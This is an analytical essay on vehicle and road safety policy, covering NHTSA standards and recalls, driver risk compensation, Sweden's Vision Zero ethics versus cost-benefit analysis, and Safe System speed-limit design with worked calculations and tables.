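Over the whole period, seat belts saved 329,715 lives and steering assemblies 79,989, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Mashaw and Harfst give 42,856 for frontal airbags. Airbags, which caused the longest fight, thus saved far fewer people than the belts already in the cars. In 1977 the agency had forecast that passive restraints would save 12,000 lives a year, assuming that most people would continue not to wear their belts. In 2012, when more than 90% of vehicles on the road had frontal airbags, the airbags saved only about a quarter of that number.

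The annual number of lives saved rose most sharply between 1984 and 1988, from 4,835 to 11,292. Kahane attributes this rise to state laws that required people to wear seat belts. The federal standard had made designers responsible, but it achieved much of its effect only after the states also put a duty on users.

Kahane's total measures the effect of the devices, which is larger than the effect of the standards. His counterfactual assumes that cars kept their 1960 technology and nobody wore a belt. Manufacturers would surely have made some improvements without being told to. Mashaw and Harfst point out that all eighteen passenger-car devices credited to standards in the agency's 2004 study had appeared in some cars before they became compulsory, and fourteen were already in at least half of new cars.

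Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, attributed 63% of the net benefits for 1968–2019 to federal requirements and the rest to voluntary action. This split depends on a judgement about what manufacturers would have done without the requirements. The agency was also evaluating its own work, which Hauer objected to in road engineering.

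Mashaw and Harfst also cite an agency estimate that nearly three-quarters of the fall in the death rate per mile between 1960 and 2002 would have happened without any of the devices. This understates the devices' importance. Kahane set the 1960 rate at 100 and estimated that safer vehicles and greater belt use alone would have reduced it to 44 by 2012. All other causes, including better roads and medicine and changes in who was driving, would have reduced it to 43 on their own. Together, the two sets of causes reduced it to 19. Whichever set an analyst counts first appears to explain about 70% of the fall, so it is fairer to call their contributions roughly equal.

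### Did drivers offset the gains?

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the early standards had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required safety devices. Peltzman used trends from before the Act to project how many deaths there would have been without it, and his projection was close to the actual number. He suggested that people in safer cars took more risks, so the standards saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal crashes.

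His data ended in 1972, when many older cars were still on the road. Kahane later estimated that safety devices prevented only about 5% of potential occupant deaths that year. An effect of that size would have been hard to find in national figures even if no driver had changed behaviour.

Kahane's method mostly measures whether people survive crashes and could miss an increase in the number of crashes, so it cannot by itself show whether drivers offset the gains. But if they had fully offset them, the part of the death rate that he attributes to everything else should have risen steeply as cars became safer, and instead it fell from 51 to 43 between 1983 and 2012. Less drink-driving and better medical care could still have hidden a partial offset.

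The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea more directly in 2003, using the different dates at which states adopted belt laws. They found that belt use reduced total road deaths, though by less than the agency had claimed. They found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless. The evidence on seat belts has not supported Peltzman's claim of a complete offset, although people adapt to some safety measures, as Elvik argued about street layouts.

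### What the recalls achieved

No one has produced an estimate for recalls comparable to Kahane's. In 1976 NHTSA's own advisory council asked whether the safety benefits of recalls justified their cost and answered, "Curiously, no one knows." Forty years later, Mashaw and Harfst found that the evidence had improved little.

Recalls probably have only a small effect on safety. In a federal survey published in 2008, the condition of the vehicle accounted for 130 of 5,471 crashes, or 2.4%, and some of those involved worn tires or brakes that no recall would have fixed. Owners have only about three-quarters of recalled vehicles repaired. Mashaw and Harfst put the full cost of recalls at roughly $4 billion a year, close to the $5.5 billion a year for the agency's major standards between 2002 and 2012.

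The economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benitez-Silva reached a more favourable result in 2011, estimating that recalling a model reduced its accidents by about 10% on average. A critic objected that they had not controlled for several other possible causes. A 10% reduction is also hard to reconcile with the small share of crashes that defects cause, unless the recalled models were much worse than the average car.

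Accident figures could miss some of the benefit of recalls. The threat of a recall gives manufacturers a reason to build and test parts more carefully, and some once advertised their good recall records. A recall may also be the only remedy for a dangerous fault in cars already on the road. When airbags made by the Japanese company Takata began to explode and injure people, a new standard would not have helped the owners of tens of millions of existing cars.

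### Standards that wait for proof

NHTSA began to issue significant standards again in the early 2000s, but Mashaw and Harfst found that it mostly required devices already in wide use. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, first appeared in American cars in 1998. The agency phased in its standard from 2009 to 2012, and 98% of the systems already in use met it. The agency has been reluctant to require newer crash-avoidance devices, saying that it needs "enough penetration" to "provide sufficient data".

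A regime that is anticipatory in law can become reactive in practice if judges or officials insist on crash data before they accept a rule. Statisticians learn how many lives a device saves by comparing deaths in cars with and without it, which requires several years of fatal crashes. Under such a demand, some people will die whom the device would have saved. Waiting has advantages, since experience with a few thousand cars might have revealed the public's hatred of the seat-belt interlock or the danger of early airbags to children. But where an AI system might cause a harm that has never occurred, no such data would exist, and requiring it would rule out acting in advance.

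Deaths can also build political support for a standard. In 2008, after a campaign by parents who had accidentally run over their own children, Congress passed a law requiring the agency to set a standard for what drivers can see behind them. The agency had argued that such accidents were rare and that it had no cost-effective remedy. It missed the 2011 deadline and issued the rule in 2014, the day before a court was due to hear a lawsuit over the delay. By then, rear cameras were standard or optional on 85% of vehicles. The agency estimated that the rule would cost between $15.9 million and $26.3 million for each life saved, though it normally valued a life at $6.1 million. It justified the cost by noting that many of the victims were children and that the driver was often a relative.

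## The refusal to trade deaths against other benefits

The American agency had to explain why it required rear cameras at a cost per life saved of well over twice the value it normally placed on a life. Under Vision Zero, an official who knows how to prevent a road death must instead explain any decision not to do so.

### The ethical rule

The Swedish ministry's 1997 memorandum, which led to the bill, said it is "never" ethically acceptable for people to die or be seriously injured on the roads. *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997) includes an English extract. The ministry thought it neither possible nor particularly meaningful to work out when Sweden could reach the goal, or at what cost.

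Tingvall and Narelle Haworth, a colleague at the Melbourne research centre, gave the rule its best-known wording in a 1999 conference paper: "Life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society." Their only exception to the priority of safety was for environmental problems that damage health. A companion rule required designers to act after every death or serious injury to prevent a similar event.

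The bill left more room for economics than this wording suggests. *En säker trafik* (1999), a report from SIKA, the Swedish government's institute for transport analysis, summarises the bill's principles. Officials should use economic analysis mainly to identify cost-effective measures. They should not use it to calculate an optimal number of deaths, because the optimal number is zero. They could still ask for the cheapest way to prevent a given number of deaths, but they should stop asking whether preventing them was worth the money. Tingvall had made much the same point in 1997, writing that designers must take every opportunity to save life unless a more cost-effective action would achieve the same result.

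### How a value of life decides what gets built

Cost-benefit analysis does ask whether preventing a death is worth the money, so it needs a value of a statistical life. Economists usually derive one from what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay €50 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay €5 million, and on average one fewer of them would die:

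€50 / (1/100,000) = €5 million

The €5 million figure describes how much the group would pay for a little more safety, not a sum for which anyone in it has agreed to die.

In the 1997 memorandum, the Swedish ministry put people's willingness to pay at almost 12 million kronor per death prevented. Medical costs, lost production and other items brought the total to 12.9 million, compared with 2.4 million for a serious injury and 140,000 for a minor one. The value of preventing a death later rose to 24 million and then, in 2018, to 40.5 million (about €3.9 million), according to The Local's *Sweden's traffic regulator increases 'value' of road safety* (2018). A crash barrier costing 30 million kronor per death prevented would have failed a cost-benefit test before the 2018 increase and passed it afterwards.

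Analysts also put a price on travel time. *ASEK 8.0* (Broberg 2024), a note on the Swedish guidelines for such analyses, gives 95 kronor an hour for testing how far the results depend on the value of time. Combined with the 2018 value of a life, this makes one death equivalent to about 426,000 hours of travel. Suppose a lower speed limit delays 10,000 drivers a day by one minute each, or about 61,000 hours a year in total. If nothing else counted, the limit would have to prevent a death roughly every seven years to be worthwhile. Under the rule Tingvall and Haworth proposed, those hours would not count against the limit, and drivers could go faster only when safer roads and vehicles allowed it.

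An authority that follows cost-benefit analysis stops adding safety measures when the next one would cost more than it is worth. Elvik, who favours the method, concedes that nobody can locate this point precisely. Researchers know the costs and effects only roughly and don't understand well how measures affect one another, so an analysis can give only a range of outcomes.

### A hypothetical budget

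Suppose a road authority has three possible projects and values a statistical life at €5 million.

| Project | Cost | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers on busy roads | €20 million | 10 | €2 million |
| Roundabouts | €32 million | 8 | €4 million |
| Barriers on quiet roads | €48 million | 6 | €8 million |

The barriers on quiet roads would cost €48 million and produce benefits of €30 million, so they fail a cost-benefit test, but they stay on the list under Vision Zero.

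If the budget is €52 million, the authority builds the same things under either approach. It funds the measures with the lowest cost per death prevented, which are the barriers on busy roads and the roundabouts, and prevents 18 deaths. If the budget is €100 million, an authority that follows cost-benefit analysis still spends only €52 million and leaves the rest for other uses. One that follows Vision Zero spends the full €100 million and prevents six more deaths.

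Even with the smaller budget, Vision Zero would change how officials treat the quiet roads. Officials using cost-benefit analysis would do nothing more there until traffic grew or the value assigned to a life rose. Under Vision Zero, the six deaths would remain an unsolved problem, so officials would have to ask for more money, find a cheaper barrier or lower the speed limit in the meantime, and explain why if they did none of these.

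### Testing the argument

The case for the rule rests on three premises:

1. Road deaths are foreseeable.
2. System designers can prevent them.
3. No gain in mobility justifies a preventable death.

If all three are true, designers must prevent road deaths even when this makes travel slower or more expensive.

The premise that road deaths are foreseeable is the easiest to defend. In the mid-1990s about 600 people a year died on Swedish roads, and Belin and colleagues reported that 4–5% of those born in Sweden each year would eventually be killed or disabled in a traffic accident. A planner cannot name the victims but can predict roughly how many there will be, and on what kinds of road. This weakens a common defence of cost-benefit analysis, that it only prices small risks to many people. Across a whole country those risks add up to a predictable number of deaths, and a government that turns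 down a safety measure is accepting some of them. Deaths are harder to predict for rare disasters such as tunnel fires, which may not appear in decades of statistics. Regulators who try to set an acceptable level of risk for a new AI model may have no statistics at all.

Whether designers can prevent the deaths depends on what they are allowed to sacrifice. Tingvall and Haworth pointed out that designers can always choose lower speeds, and that at low enough speeds almost no crash causes serious injury. Designers who cannot lower speeds can prevent fewer deaths. Tingvall and Haworth doubted, for example, that a car could ever protect its occupants in a fast head-on collision with a truck. They also assumed that everyone would wear a seat belt and that road users would be "encouraged or forced" to use the system as intended. SIKA reported that about half of the car occupants killed in Sweden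 in 1997 were not wearing belts, and that 19% of the drivers killed had been drinking. Designers could have saved many of these people only by controlling their behavior.

Vision Zero's most disputed claim is that no gain in mobility justifies a preventable death. Taken literally, it would require closing the roads, since even slow traffic sometimes kills. No advocate of Vision Zero proposes this, and Tingvall and Haworth wrote of a "virtually safe" system. Their defenders hold a weaker version, that a government may have to tolerate a trade-off for now but should never regard it as the right answer. Governments already think this way about murder. The police have limited budgets and cannot prevent every murder, but no minister sets an optimal number of murders as a target.

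The Swedish Transport Administration makes a similar comparison in *This is Vision Zero*, arguing that people take for granted that accidents on the railways, at sea, in the air and at work should not kill. In Sweden in the early 1990s, commercial airlines had no deaths per billion kilometres travelled and the state railways had 0.07, compared with 5.8 for car drivers and 44.6 for pedestrians.

In *Ethics and transport safety policy* (2005), the philosopher Beate Elvebakk rejects the comparison. She argues that most drivers are private individuals and that road travel is closer to skiing or swimming, where society accepts some deaths because people choose the risk. The transport researcher Richard Allsop argued in the same year that people use the roads to live full lives, and that safety may be traded for this. Elvebakk's analogy is weak, because most people who die on the roads were not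 looking for danger. They had to get to work, and some were pedestrians hit by somebody else's car. Allsop's point is harder to dismiss, because most people accept a little danger to see their friends or get home sooner, and a rule that gives these things no weight does not describe how they live. His point supports the weaker version of the premise better than the literal one.

### Deaths elsewhere

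Elvik (1999), in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?*, argued that Vision Zero might cause more deaths than it prevented. He devised a hypothetical programme that would reduce road deaths in Norway from about 300 a year to about 90. He reasoned that a costly programme would cause deaths elsewhere by making the country poorer, because richer people tend to live longer. His estimates of the loss of income that leads to one additional death ranged from 25 million to 317 million Norwegian kroner. At 25 million, the programme would cause about 1,355 deaths a year and prevent 210, a net increase of 1,145.

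The result depends heavily on which estimate Elvik used for the amount of lost income that leads to one death. His result implies lost income of about 34 billion kroner a year. If one death results from every 317 million kroner lost, the same loss would cause only about 107 deaths, and the programme would save about 100 lives a year on balance. The deaths caused and prevented would be equal at about 161 million kroner per death, well inside Elvik's range. He was suitably cautious, concluding only that nobody could rule out that a massive effort against road deaths would increase deaths overall.

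Critics also doubt the link between income and mortality. Life expectancy depends on both a country's total income and how equally the country shares it, and researchers don't understand the mechanisms well. Safety spending is also income for the people who build road barriers, though they might otherwise have built something else of value.

A simpler version of the objection, which needs no theory about income, is that a hospital might save more lives with the same money. The Swedish rule forbids exchanging life for "other benefits", but it does not specify what to do when the other benefit is also somebody's life. A government could compare the cost of preventing a death on the roads and in hospitals, and spend the money where that cost is lowest. That would be reasonable, but it would limit road safety spending in a way the rule does not.

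Elvik also argued that, taken to an extreme, the goal of minimising deaths would require a government to hold a "survival lottery", in which people drawn at random are killed so that their organs can save several others. This is a good argument against minimising deaths by whatever means. It applies less to the Swedish rule, which forbids exchanges such as killing one person to benefit others.

In another report from 1999, Elvik estimated that measures whose benefits exceeded their costs could prevent about 180 road deaths a year in Norway. His Vision Zero programme would have prevented 210. The two figures may rest on different assumptions, but they suggest that cost-benefit analysis would have justified preventing most of the deaths that the programme could prevent. Norway was not doing even that much, and for most road deaths this failure to carry out measures that both sides supported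 mattered more than the dispute over ethics.

### Whether aiming for zero is irrational

When the Swedish ministry sent its memorandum out for comment, the county council of Jämtland and the municipality of Täby called the goal of Vision Zero unrealistic. In 2005 researchers interviewed 20 local politicians responsible for road safety, and most described Vision Zero as important but unrealistic. A few saw no point in an impossible vision, while others thought no other goal was morally acceptable. Critics of similar "zero harm" programmes in mining and construction have argued that people become cynical, and try less hard, when they know they will fail.

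*Vision Zero – Is it irrational?* (Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson, 2007) defends the goal by applying Edvardsson and Hansson's 2005 general theory of rational goal-setting. *Rational policy goals* (Rosencrantz, 2006) explains that, under this theory, a rational goal has to guide action, so it must be precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating. A goal is approachable if people can get closer to it, whether or not they can reach it, as when political movements pursue liberty and justice. Vision Zero easily meets this condition because a road authority can almost always prevent more deaths.

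Rosencrantz found more problems with the other conditions. Vision Zero has no deadline, so it is never too late to achieve it, and a government that misses an interim target can adopt an easier one. Progress is also hard to judge. Deaths had fallen since 1997 but serious injuries had not, so measuring Sweden's overall progress required deciding how many injuries are as bad as one death. Rosencrantz suggested using willingness to pay for this, which would bring back the economists' method. He left open whether the goal motivates people, since that requires evidence, but concluded that Vision Zero met all four conditions at least minimally.

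This answers the charge of irrationality, but it does not show that officials work harder toward zero deaths than they would toward a difficult target with a deadline.

### Freedom and fairness

Mattias Ekelund, writing for the Swedish free-market think tank Timbro in 1999, argued that people should be free to go without a seat belt or helmet. Elvebakk later extended the charge of paternalism to alcohol interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. Drivers can still choose to break a ban and risk the penalty, but an interlock removes that choice.

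Supporters of Vision Zero reply that drunk and speeding drivers endanger other people, so stopping them is not paternalism. This is convincing for interlocks and speed limiters, but less so for helmets and seat belts, which mainly protect the wearer. Belin and colleagues list both helmets and seat belts among the requirements of safe road traffic. A government can defend compulsory helmets, but it has to admit that it is partly protecting people from their own choices.

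The complaints about unfairness come mostly from the United States, where cities adopted Vision Zero and relied on the police to carry it out. In New York in 2017, officers confiscated more than 900 electric bicycles and issued nearly 1,800 criminal summonses, according to the researcher Do Lee. Most of the riders were immigrant delivery workers, and Lee found little evidence that they had caused serious injuries. Other critics warned that more traffic stops would increase discrimination against Black drivers.

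These are serious objections to what the cities did, but the Swedish policy moved responsibility from users to designers, and the 1997 memorandum required designers to plan streets around the needs of the most vulnerable road users. A city that fines delivery riders but leaves a dangerous street unchanged is still following the older approach under a new name. Even a city that does rebuild its streets may do so unfairly, by starting in the neighbourhoods that can best afford it.

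### How far Sweden follows the rule

Sweden never put Vision Zero above all its other transport goals. According to SIKA's report, the overall objective of transport policy in the late 1990s was an economically efficient and sustainable supply of transport for people and businesses throughout the country. Zero deaths was part of one of five long-term goals under that objective, alongside accessibility, transport quality, the environment and regional development. Värnild and Johansson, researchers at Mälardalen University, report that zero deaths has been part of one of two transport goals since 2009, and that the government has not specified what each authority must contribute to it.

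The government also set interim targets above zero. It wanted at least 50% fewer deaths in 2007 than in 1996, which the Swedish Road Administration's *Management by objectives* (2008) gives as a maximum of 270. A later target was 220 deaths by 2020. Such targets are compatible with the rule if they only mark stages on the way to zero. But the government had told SIKA to propose targets that could be met at acceptable costs and sacrifices. SIKA added that it might be right to reconsider a target if the costs were unacceptably high compared with those of meeting other goals. Officials could therefore still weigh deaths against money when deciding how quickly to approach the final goal, though not when choosing it.

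Speed limits show the trade-off most clearly. Vision Zero derives them from injury tolerance, but SIKA's working group assumed that large reductions would be neither cost-effective nor compatible with the other transport goals. It expected the public to accept lower limits on the most dangerous stretches, but acknowledged that this would fall far short of what the interim target required. The bill had allowed economic analysis for choosing between safety measures, and because the group's definition of cost-effectiveness counted longer journeys as a cost, travel time became a factor in the decision again.

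Cost-benefit analysis remains part of Swedish transport planning. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Analysmetod och samhällsekonomiska kalkylvärden för transportsektorn* (2024) contains the guidelines for all such analyses by the agency or on its behalf. In its 2026 manual for estimating the safety effects of road measures, the agency still calls Vision Zero the basis of road safety work in Sweden. Its planners therefore assign a monetary value to preventing a road death while working toward a goal that treats every such death as unacceptable.

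The law also does little to make designers justify inaction. Belin and Per Tillgren studied attempts to change this between 1997 and 2009, and found that conflict began when the authorities that would have to pay saw what a law might cost. All road users would share the benefits, while the costs would fall on a few road administrations. The government rejected the proposal. Belin and Tillgren were not sure that Sweden needed such a law, since the state had other ways to influence designers. Tingvall has since suggested that a legal "duty of care" may be necessary to get rid of trade-offs in road safety.

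## How Safe System design prevents deaths

A government that adopts the goal of zero deaths still has to decide what to build and how fast people may drive. The Safe System method lets engineers work this out for a road where nobody has crashed yet.

### From human error to a speed limit

Safe System engineers accept that people will make mistakes and crash, so they design roads to limit the harm a crash does. They start from injury tolerance, the force a human body can take without death or serious injury. In their 1999 paper, Tingvall and Haworth concluded that no foreseeable crash should subject anyone to more than this force. Engineers must therefore identify the worst crash that could happen on a given road and set the speed so that people would survive it without lasting harm.

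If the resulting speed is too low for the traffic the road must carry, the engineer has to change the road before raising the limit. A barrier can rule out head-on crashes, and a bridge can keep pedestrians away from cars. Minor crashes matter much less than serious ones. Tingvall and Haworth observed that a safe junction might even have more crashes than a dangerous one, as long as no crash at the safe junction could do serious harm.

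Speed matters so much because a car's kinetic energy, which a crash has to absorb, rises with the square of its speed. For a car weighing 1,500 kg, the energy is:

- at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second): ½ × 1,500 × 13.9² ≈ 145,000 joules
- at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second): ½ × 1,500 × 8.3² ≈ 52,000 joules

Cutting the speed by 40% removes 64% of the energy. The car's weight makes no difference to that percentage, since (30/50)² = 0.36.

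How badly a crash hurts somebody also depends on what collides with what. Researchers measure this with delta-v, the change in velocity of a person or vehicle in the crash. *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review by the British charity Road Safety Foundation, gives several examples. A car hardly slows down when it hits a pedestrian, so the pedestrian's delta-v is about equal to the car's speed. If a car travelling at 40 mph hits the side of an identical stationary car, each changes speed by about 20 mph. In a head-on crash between identical cars at equal speeds, each car's delta-v equals its own speed. If one vehicle is much heavier, the people in the lighter one undergo most of the change.

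Tingvall and Haworth proposed a maximum of 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 km/h where one car can hit another from the side, and 70 km/h where cars can meet head-on. Where a car can hit only the road's infrastructure, they thought 100 km/h or more would be possible. They assumed that cars would be well designed and that everyone would wear a seat belt. In the more detailed Dutch version, SWOV recommends 15 km/h in residential streets where people walk in the carriageway. For a limit of 130 km/h, it provisionally calls for at least 14.5 metres free of obstacles beside the road, unless a barrier shields them.

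### How well the evidence supports the limits

The 1999 limits were informed guesses. *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*, by a Swedish expert group that included Rizzi, Boström and Tingvall, acknowledges that no data existed at the time to validate them. Later attempts to test the limits failed because speed data were incomplete and some car models were much safer than others.

Many engineers instead relied on three graphs that Per Wramborg, a Swedish researcher, published in 2005. They show the risk of death rising steeply above roughly the same three speeds. The Road Safety Foundation found that nobody could tell what data the graphs were based on, or whether the car occupants had worn seat belts. The graphs also leave out serious injuries, which Vision Zero is meant to prevent as well.

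Researchers have since studied the effect of impact speed most thoroughly for pedestrians. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies and estimated that a pedestrian's risk of dying is about 5% when hit at 30 km/h, 13% at 40 km/h and 29% at 50 km/h. Reducing the impact speed from 50 to 30 km/h would therefore prevent about five in six of the deaths that occur at 50 km/h.

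Early studies had put the risks much higher, at 80–90% for an impact at 60 km/h, because their samples included too large a share of deaths. Suppose 10% of pedestrians hit by cars in a country die, but researchers study 20 cases of which 3 (15%) were fatal. Unless they adjust for the difference, they will overestimate the risk at every speed. A 2011 review of 11 studies attributed the high early figures to this sampling bias and estimated the risk at 60 km/h to be only about 20%.

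Hussain and colleagues included studies that had made no such adjustment. They argued that this mattered little because risk rose with speed almost as steeply in the adjusted studies. But including too many deaths in a sample mainly raises the whole curve and barely changes its steepness, so their test could have missed the problem. British researchers who weighted their data to match national totals found a risk of only 7% at 30 mph (48 km/h). The true risk at 50 km/h may therefore be well below 29%.

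The case for 30 km/h is stronger when serious injuries are counted as well as deaths. A German study found that a 46-year-old pedestrian hit at 29 km/h had a 10% risk of serious injury or death. An Australian analysis estimated the same risk at about 20 km/h. Older people are more fragile, so a speed that is safe for the average pedestrian may not be safe for them.

Most researchers now treat a 10% risk of serious injury or death as the limit for a "safe" speed. The Road Safety Foundation explains that no speed carries zero risk, and that too few people are seriously injured at low speeds for researchers to estimate smaller risks reliably. A stricter limit would make the "safe" speed much lower. Rizzi and colleagues cite American data on head-on crashes in which the risk of serious injury was 10% at 53 km/h and 1% at 28 km/h.

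Two later sets of recommendations show how far the limits can move. Speeds are in km/h.

| Worst possible crash | Tingvall and Haworth, 1999 | Road Safety Foundation, for British roads | Rizzi and colleagues, for cars built from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits pedestrian | 30 | 32; 16 where pedestrians are numerous or especially vulnerable | 40 with clear views; otherwise 5–7 |
| Side impact | 50 | 48 between cars; 32 with heavy goods vehicles | 60 between cars; 40 with heavy vehicles or motorcycles |
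| Head-on crash | 70 | 48 between cars; 32 with heavy goods vehicles | 80 between cars; 50 with heavy vehicles |
| Crash with roadside only | 100+ | Current speeds, if roadsides protect those who leave the road | 100+ with continuous barriers |

The Swedish group allowed higher speeds mainly because it assumed that future cars would brake automatically before a crash and protect people better. Its figures came from expert consensus and depend on technology that manufacturers may not deliver. Both sets of recommendations also correct a serious omission in the 1999 limits for side impacts and head-on crashes, which considered only cars even though a car can also meet a truck on most rural roads. The method bases limits on the worst possible crash, so by its own standard 70 km/h was too high for those roads.

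### How deaths change with average speed

Risk curves describe what happens once a crash has begun. A road authority also needs to know how many deaths to expect across a whole road if traffic slows down, which changes both the number of crashes and their severity. The usual tool is the power model, which Nilsson (2004) set out in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, building on work he had presented in 1981. For fatal crashes, it is:

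fatal crashes after = fatal crashes before × (new mean speed / old mean speed)⁴

Nilsson derived the exponents from the laws of physics. He used 4 for fatal crashes, 3 for fatal and serious crashes together and 2 for all injury crashes. If mean speed falls from 90 to 80 km/h on a road network with 100 fatal crashes a year, the calculation is:

100 × (80/90)⁴ ≈ 62

An 11% reduction in speed would prevent about 38% of fatal crashes. Deaths should fall by slightly more, because slower crashes also tend to kill fewer of the people involved.

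Researchers agree that the effect is large but disagree about the exponent and the shape of the curve. *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, 2009) analysed 526 estimates from 115 studies and concluded that urban and rural roads needed different versions of the model. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019) used only recent studies and raised the exponent to 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. With an exponent of 5.5, the same fall in speed would reduce 100 deaths to about 52.

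Under the rival exponential model, the percentage cut in deaths depends on how many km/h speed falls. Under the power model, slowing from 30 to 20 km/h cuts deaths by the same percentage as slowing from 90 to 60, because both are reductions of one third. This seems unlikely, and the exponential model does not imply it. With the coefficient of 0.08 that Elvik and colleagues recommend, slowing from 90 to 80 km/h would reduce 100 deaths to about 45 (100 × e^(−0.08 × 10)).

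Both models fit the data very well, so the fit does not show which is right. The 2019 exponent for deaths is based on only 18 estimates. When Elvik and colleagues included roads with mean speeds above 95 km/h, their calculation implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. They found this implausible and used slower roads for their recommended figures.

### What happened when authorities changed the limits

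Drivers rarely slow down by as much as the limit falls. When Norway lowered the limit from 90 to 80 km/h on 393 km of road, mean speed fell by only 2.9 km/h. The power model with an exponent of 5.5 predicts 17% fewer deaths for this drop in speed, and the evaluation found 22% fewer. But the sections had so few deaths that the decrease in deaths could easily have been due to chance.

Elvik and colleagues collected the results of this and other before-and-after studies:

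| Place | Change in limit (km/h) | Change in mean speed (km/h) | Deaths | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 90 to 80 | 85.1 to 82.2 | −22% | −12% |
| Norway | 80 to 70 | 75.3 to 71.2 | −29% | −18% |
| South Australia, urban | 60 to 50 | 55.8 to 52.0 | −37% | −23% |
| Regional Queensland | 60 to 50 | 47.4 to 45.8 | not given | −19% |
| Canada, residential | 50 to 40 | 50.5 to 47.2 | not given | −50% |
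| Hungary | 80 to 90 | 78.0 to 80.1 | +13% | not given |

The urban results are encouraging, and the figures for injury crashes are more reliable than those for deaths because there were many more injury crashes. Regression to the mean is less of a concern in South Australia than at black spots, because the state changed its general urban limit rather than selecting streets with unusually bad records. Some of the fall could still reflect a general improvement in road safety.

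The results vary. Injury crashes rose by 45% on 4.8 km of American road after a lower speed limit reduced mean speed by about 6 km/h. They dropped by 39% on 21 km of other American roads, where mean speed fell by 9.5 km/h.

Elvik and colleagues suspect that modern cars have made speed more important. A driver with electronic stability control and emergency brake assistance may avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas an older car would have crashed at both speeds. They cite exponents of about 1.5, 6.5 and 10.3 from successive studies of streets with mean speeds of around 55 km/h, but the 6.5 is for deaths and the other two are for injury crashes. The second study's exponent for injury crashes is about 3.8. The exponents still rise, but three studies from different countries are weak evidence for a trend.

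### Removing the worst crash from a road

Lower speeds increase travel time, so road authorities often prefer to rebuild the road. A roundabout replaces fast side impacts with slower crashes at a shallower angle. This helps explain why, in the study that impressed Tingvall in 1995, roundabouts prevented so many deaths but so few minor injuries.

The 2+1 road does the same for head-on crashes. Tingvall and Haworth's limits hold traffic on an undivided road to 70 km/h. With a cable barrier down the middle and protected roadsides, the same road could carry traffic at 100 km/h. The cover of the OECD's *Towards Zero* (2008) shows a coastal highway north of Wellington, New Zealand, where engineers installed a median barrier in 2004 after a series of fatal crashes. Sweden's first 2+1 road was also on a stretch where people had already died.

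Roadside barriers protect people whose cars leave the road. Rizzi and colleagues cite a 2011 evaluation of wire rope barriers in Victoria, Australia, which found that flexible barriers reduced serious injuries in such crashes by about 90% on fast rural roads. Paved shoulders with painted and rumble-strip edge lines, which only help drivers stay on the road, reduced the number of these crashes by 20–30%. The comparison favours designs that still protect people after the driver makes a mistake.

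Engineers can also find dangerous roads without waiting for a crash record. Tingvall and Haworth proposed rating each road on its roadsides, lane separation, junctions and protection for people outside cars, and using traffic volume to decide which roads to improve first. An authority that chose roads this way would avoid the main error of black spot treatment, because a road's rating, unlike its crash count, doesn't vary by chance.

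### Shared responsibility and layers of protection

Road users share responsibility for safety, but designers must act if users fail. Rizzi, Fredriksson and Krafft (2023), in *Government Status Report, Sweden 2023*, describe how the Swedish Transport Administration applied this principle to the fatal crashes of 2016–2018. In up to 69% of them, someone made a mistake and the crash was too severe for the protection available. Up to 26% of those who died would have survived with a seat belt, helmet or similar protection. Up to 18% had deliberately and seriously broken the rules, usually by severe speeding.

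The agency counted minor speeding as a mistake, which put more of the deaths in the group that better design should prevent. Designers also have a duty to address neglect and deliberate violations. Car makers can fit more effective reminders for people who neglect to wear seat belts, and in-car technology can curb deliberate speeding. The agency also wants the police to keep enforcing the rules.

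Layers of protection are meant to keep one failure from killing anyone. The car's structure, belts and airbags protect the body in a crash. Automatic braking slows the car before impact, and a lower speed limit means the car has less energy to begin with. Nævestad and colleagues also list emergency medicine among the six areas of Safe System work, since a fast ambulance can save someone the other layers failed to protect.

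The layers are less independent than this suggests. Rizzi, Boström and colleagues allow 80 km/h on undivided roads used only by cars because they expect automatic braking to cut the speed by 20 km/h before impact and the car to protect its occupants at 60. If the automatic braking fails to react, or the road is icy, the cars may collide at 80. In American crash tests with existing cars, the estimated risk of serious injury was 15% at 64 km/h and 59% at 80. The higher limit already relies on automatic braking, so the braking is no longer a reserve. A road authority that wanted a backup would set the limit at 60 km/h and treat automatic braking as extra protection.

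Some layers also work only if another layer works. A motorcycle's leg protection, for example, helps only if the motorcycle is still upright when it crashes, which depends on its antilock brakes.

### Tracking speed and belt use

Sweden sets targets for conditions that are known to affect deaths, and officials review them with other organisations at a conference each year. A country with about 200 road deaths a year could easily see the number rise or fall by 14 through chance alone. Mean speed and belt use show much sooner whether a policy is working. The status report gives these levels for 2020, along with those the Swedish Transport Administration considers necessary to meet the 2030 target:

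| Indicator | 2020 | Needed by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic within the speed limit, national roads | 49% | 80% |
| Traffic within the speed limit, municipal roads | 67% | 80% |
| Urban roads with a limit of 30–40 km/h | 65% | 99% |
| Traffic on divided roads, where the limit is 80 km/h or more | 65% | 70% |
| Car occupants wearing seat belts | 97.9% | 99.5% |
| Cyclists wearing helmets | 47% | 80% |
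| Traffic with sober drivers | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The table shows officials where to act. Almost everyone in Sweden wears a belt, but about half the traffic on national roads is speeding.

An indicator is useful only if it is closely related to deaths, and the agency needed records of past deaths to establish that relationship. To work out what level each indicator had to reach, its analysts went through recent fatal crashes one by one and asked which ones the planned improvements would have prevented. The indicators give officials earlier warning than a death count would, but they could not have replaced the investigation of deaths.

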